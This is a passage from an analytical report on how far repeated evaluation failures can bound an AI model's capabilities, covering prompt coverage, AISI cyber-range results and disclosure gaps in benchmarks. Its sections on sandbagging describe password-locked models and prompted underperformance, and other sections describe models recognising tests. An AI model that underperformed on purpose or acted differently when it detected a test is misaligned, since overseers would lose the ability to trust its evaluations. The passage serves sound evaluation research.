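In the same study, the researchers randomly selected 30% of the 7,725 rewrites and used them to predict how likely the worst of the other 70% was to exceed various levels of harm. The predictions were reliable. A random split ensures that both groups contain the same kinds of question, but after a product launch, the public may ask in ways that nobody on the evaluation team thought of.

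A small gap in coverage can account for most of the upper bound. Suppose 90% of users' wordings resemble the evaluator's sample, for which the upper bound on the average success rate is 2.95%, and the other 10% are of a kind the evaluator never tried. The untried wordings could all succeed, so the average over all users could be as high as 12.7%. Testing more wordings like those in the sample could not bring this bound below 10%.

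Jones and colleagues suggest that real requests from a beta test could partly correct for differences between test queries and deployment queries, though not for changes in what users ask over time. For dangerous tasks, developers may have few real requests to learn from. Skilled misusers also revise their requests based on what the model does, rather than sampling prompts at random, and pass on whatever works, so even a perfect sample of first requests would understate what they can achieve.

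### Causes that every variant shares

Some causes of failure affect every variant in the population, such as a missing tool, too low an output limit or a lack of fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The bound on the population average may still be correct, but it doesn't apply to someone who has the tool, a higher output limit or the means to fine-tune the model.

Published results show how much an assumption about shared causes can matter. The four-step record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse comes from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra and found that each model failed all forty attempts. Phuong and colleagues treated the steps as independent and reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

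That figure is so low because the calculation multiplies four small probabilities. Multiplying them is wrong if the same circumstances that let a model pass one step also let it pass the others. In that case, the attempts at all four steps estimate a single probability, and forty independent failures give it an upper bound of about 9% with 97.5% confidence. If a single hidden cause produced all forty failures, the same record would give an upper bound of 97.5%.

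The 95% attached to a bound therefore measures only the uncertainty from sampling. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a separate probability to express confidence in the overall claim that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the set-up lacks something a misuser could supply, another thousand failures in the same set-up won't reduce that 20%, but adding the missing tool, raising the budget or fine-tuning the model might.

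### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose (*sandbagging*). Kaur points out that if one decision by the model governs every attempt, all the attempts together provide no more information than that decision does.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect such a model. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were harmless. A blue team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

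In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly.

A password-locked model is an extreme case in which almost no prompt variant works. An evaluator could test thousands of sensible wordings without including the password. The upper bound on the average success rate over those wordings would be correct, but anyone who knew the password could still use the model's full ability.

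Training recovered the hidden ability much more effectively than prompting. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to one of the test's questions restored every sandbagging model's full performance, but training on tests where the model wasn't sandbagging did not. Training on that single answer sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it harder to tell which models had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal ability that prompting misses even in a model that isn't sandbagging.

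These models were artificial, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals may be harder to restore. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear correct answers. The experiment does not estimate how often sandbagging occurs in released models.

Ordinary models can underperform when someone tells them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models were tested normally on MMLU and then told to aim for particular accuracy levels. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this prompting. The experiment shows that models can control their scores, but it doesn't show that they would do so without being asked.

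A model's ability to fail deliberately may depend on the type of task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), certain prompts led models to underperform deliberately, and 99.3% of these decisions appeared in the models' written reasoning and caused the wrong answers. On programming tasks, models wrote that they intended to fail but still produced correct code. This is mildly reassuring for tests scored by running a program, at least when a prompt caused the underperformance. The red team in the auditing game instead trained models to underperform, so those models needn't write anything about it.

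### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer's own report in which researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

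*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested when working on its tasks. It treats this rate as a lower bound on how often they recognised a test, since a model may recognise one without writing that it has.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that altered models' awareness of being tested. The effects on safety-relevant behaviour differed in size and even in direction from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that found reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. These studies mostly concern how safely or honestly models behave, so they give little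 indication of how often recognition lowers a model's score on a difficult task.

Rotating prompts could help a little, because test awareness varies from prompt to prompt. But rewording the instructions doesn't change the rest of the environment. If the model recognises the test from an empty server or an implausible company network, that clue remains under all hundred wordings.

*A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A capability evaluator who suspects that a model scored lower because it recognised the test must likewise decide whether to issue an assessment, since no number of further failures in that environment would show whether the model lacks the capability.

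## What do published capability tests vary, and what do they hold fixed?

To infer a bound on capability from a series of failures, a reader needs to know how many attempts the evaluator made and how many set-ups those attempts covered. Published results often omit the number of attempts, and even the best-documented tests tend to use one set-up throughout.

### What developers disclose

Companies usually publish benchmark scores for a new model in an announcement or a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, collected 61 such sources, along with benchmark papers and leaderboards, for five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Thirty-four of the 61 don't state the number of attempts per task, 42 give no token limit and 47 give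 no time limit. The list doesn't cover whether the prompt wording or the system prompt changed between attempts.

Whether a company discloses the number of attempts per task seems to depend on the benchmark as much as on the company. Anthropic reports five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and between five and 15 for Opus 4.6, but its Opus 4.7 announcement gives no number for SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. OpenAI gives no number for GPT-5.4 on either benchmark, although it reported a single attempt per problem when it tested GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists one attempt per task on SWE-Bench Pro and no number for Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard rules call for five attempts per task, which is probably why Anthropic reports the number for that benchmark.

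These benchmarks measure usefulness rather than danger, and companies sometimes document their safety tests better. The Anthropic figures compared in *Limits of Statistical Assurance*, for example, came from 30 attempts per task. But five failures in five attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do something, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate in that set-up is still 45%.

### What academic papers disclose

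In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

The median gap is given as 10.85 points in the paper's abstract and as 10.45 points across 12,668 papers in its results section. The 10.45-point gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Starace reports the 10.85 figure as covering 4,766 papers, but that is the number of papers whose full text the auditors could retrieve.

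The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Fewer than a fifth of the full texts give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication when they had no date. The median gap falls to 3.8 points if they assume a full year and rises to 14.8 if they assume no delay. Among the 746 scored papers that give a date, the median gap is 3.5 points.

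The gap also measures only which model the researchers chose, not how they prompted it. The audit's figures on disclosure are more relevant here. A language model extracted them from the full texts:

- 72% of the papers describe their prompting strategy;
- 21% of those testing a model that can reason at length state whether that mode was on;
- 6% of those testing a model that can use tools disclose tool use;
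- 1.2% (36 of 3,052) disclose every part of the set-up that applies to their model.

Yet about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so a doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a test of GPT-4o mini without tools or a reasoning mode.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether the negative findings came from the weakest models and found no sign that they did. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. This comparison can't show how many of the negative findings a better prompt would have reversed.

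They also estimate that nine downgrades would take Claude Opus 4.6 from 80.8% to 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Three of the downgrades involve switching to an older model and the other six are interpolated from the nearest public results, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of prompts or scaffolds alone.

### Five or ten runs in one set-up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, publishes more detail about its runs. The table covers its cyber tests and the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI.

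| Test | Runs per model and task | Token limit per run | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag tasks | 10 for older models, 5 from GPT-5 onwards | 2.5 million | Average success rate |
| Harder capture-the-flag tasks | 5 | 50 million | Average success rate |
| 32-step network attack, newest models | 10 | 100 million | Average steps, with the range across runs, and number of complete attacks |
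| Five general benchmarks | 5 with feedback and 5 without | 5 to 30 million | Average score |

AISI doesn't mention changing the wording or scaffold between runs of its cyber tests, and it doesn't convert failures into an upper bound. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately held the scaffold and prompts fixed and varied the resources instead. They gave models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers within a run. In half of the runs, they also told the models whether each answer was right.

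Larger token budgets helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 points, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limits are already high, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder, a trade outlet, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. An evaluator with a lower limit could have repeated those tasks indefinitely without succeeding.

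More tokens don't help a model that has stopped producing new answers. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a judge model rated at least three consecutive answers as equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of the runs with feedback ended this way, and only 0.3% ended because the budget ran out. After each failure, the model received feedback that its answer was wrong and a prompt inviting it to try a substantially different approach. A different wording or scaffold might have led to new answers in some of those runs, but the experiment used only one scaffold and one set of prompts, so it can't show how many.

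### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Models work in a ReAct loop with a standard set of security tools. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

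Ten runs in one set-up were enough to show that Mythos Preview can carry out a complete attack on this network, since a single success proves it. Its success rate is still very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65%, but even at 7%, someone with ten tries would have about an even chance of at least one complete attack. Trying other prompts could only have raised the estimate of what the model can do at its best. As AISI points out, the result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

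The ten failures of Opus 4.6 are much harder to interpret. They give a 95% upper bound of 26% on its rate of complete attacks with that prompt, that scaffold and 100 million tokens. If the rate were 26%, an attacker who made ten more attempts in the same AISI set-up would have a 95% chance of at least one complete attack.

Extending the claim to other wordings weakens it further, by an amount that depends on how much success rates are assumed to vary between wordings. If they vary as little as they did for Dalal and colleagues, with a ρ of about 0.03, the beta-binomial model raises the bound only from 26% to 29%, and the small number of runs is a bigger problem than the single prompt. In the worst case the bound is 95%, as it is for any single wording. Running ten wordings once each would have kept the bound on the average success rate at 26% without any such assumption.

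Some models had fewer than ten full runs. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Treating all 15 as equal failures would give an upper bound of 18%, while the five long runs alone give 45%. AISI reports elsewhere that no model it tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, so the short runs were almost certain to fail whatever the model's skill. The 45% bound is therefore the right one for an attacker with a large budget.

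AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This is weak evidence that the success rate rose, because if both versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time.

The second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, offers somewhat better evidence of progress. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned against concluding from the earlier failure that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. Further full runs that stopped at the same obstacle would not have tested the industrial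 part.

Counting completed steps shows where runs stop, so an evaluator could save the state of the network just before a common sticking point and test many prompts from there, at a fraction of the cost of full runs. A success would show only that the model can get past that obstacle, so the evaluator would still need some full runs with the best prompts to test whether it can complete the whole attack.

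### Why evaluators keep the set-up fixed

Tests hold conditions fixed mainly so that models can be compared. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that each model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. For this estimate, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate the figure. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The design is sensible for following a trend, but a failure under the limit does not show that a model is unable to do the task.

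Evaluators may also discard variants they already have so that scores are comparable. McFadyen and colleagues used a copy of SWE-Bench Pro that comes with two versions of the prompt for each task, but they kept only one so that their method would match published results.

Their rule for counting a task as within a model's reach also suits comparison. It requires success in at least two of the independent runs, to exclude lucky one-offs. If a model solves a dangerous task 10% of the time, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice. For a safety case, one real success is enough, but under this rule it would usually not count.

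A fixed scaffold can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, note that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold, while changing only the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. They accept two ways to compare models fairly. Evaluators can run every model with one disclosed scaffold, or run every model with the same several scaffolds and report how much of the variation each source explains. The second way avoids relying on a single scaffold. The same approach works for prompt wording, because no model has an advantage in the choice of prompts if all of them get the same ten. AISI could have done this on The Last Ones without extra runs.

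Expense is a stronger reason to repeat one set-up, but it mainly counts against testing every combination of prompt and scaffold. Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens per model. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models ten times on each of 398 tasks, for a total of 23,880 runs. Repeating the whole experiment with each of three prompts would have taken 71,640 runs. Giving each existing run its own prompt would have meant writing and checking the prompts, but no extra runs. New scaffolds take far more work, and an evaluator may manage only two or three.

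Evaluators shouldn't shorten runs to fit in more variants. If an evaluator split 100 million tokens evenly among ten prompts on The Last Ones, all ten attempts would probably fail because 10 million tokens is too few. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long, on their five benchmarks. The short runs did better on average, solving 72% of Terminal-Bench tasks compared with 66% for the long run. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with the short runs. Splitting the budget may hurt results more as models get better at using long runs.

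Reproducibility is the weakest of the three reasons. Another laboratory can rerun a published list of twenty prompts as exactly as it can rerun one, provided the evaluator records which prompt each run used. Evaluators may have good reason to keep prompts for dangerous tasks private, whether they use one prompt or twenty.

According to Starace, METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study and did lighter work on the rest. The extra tuning makes the results for those two models better estimates of what they can do, but comparisons with the other models less even. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their own results in the same way. A lower bound is useful for warning that a model can already do something,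 but a developer can't use a low score to argue that a model can't do something if the test's designers expect better elicitation to raise that score.
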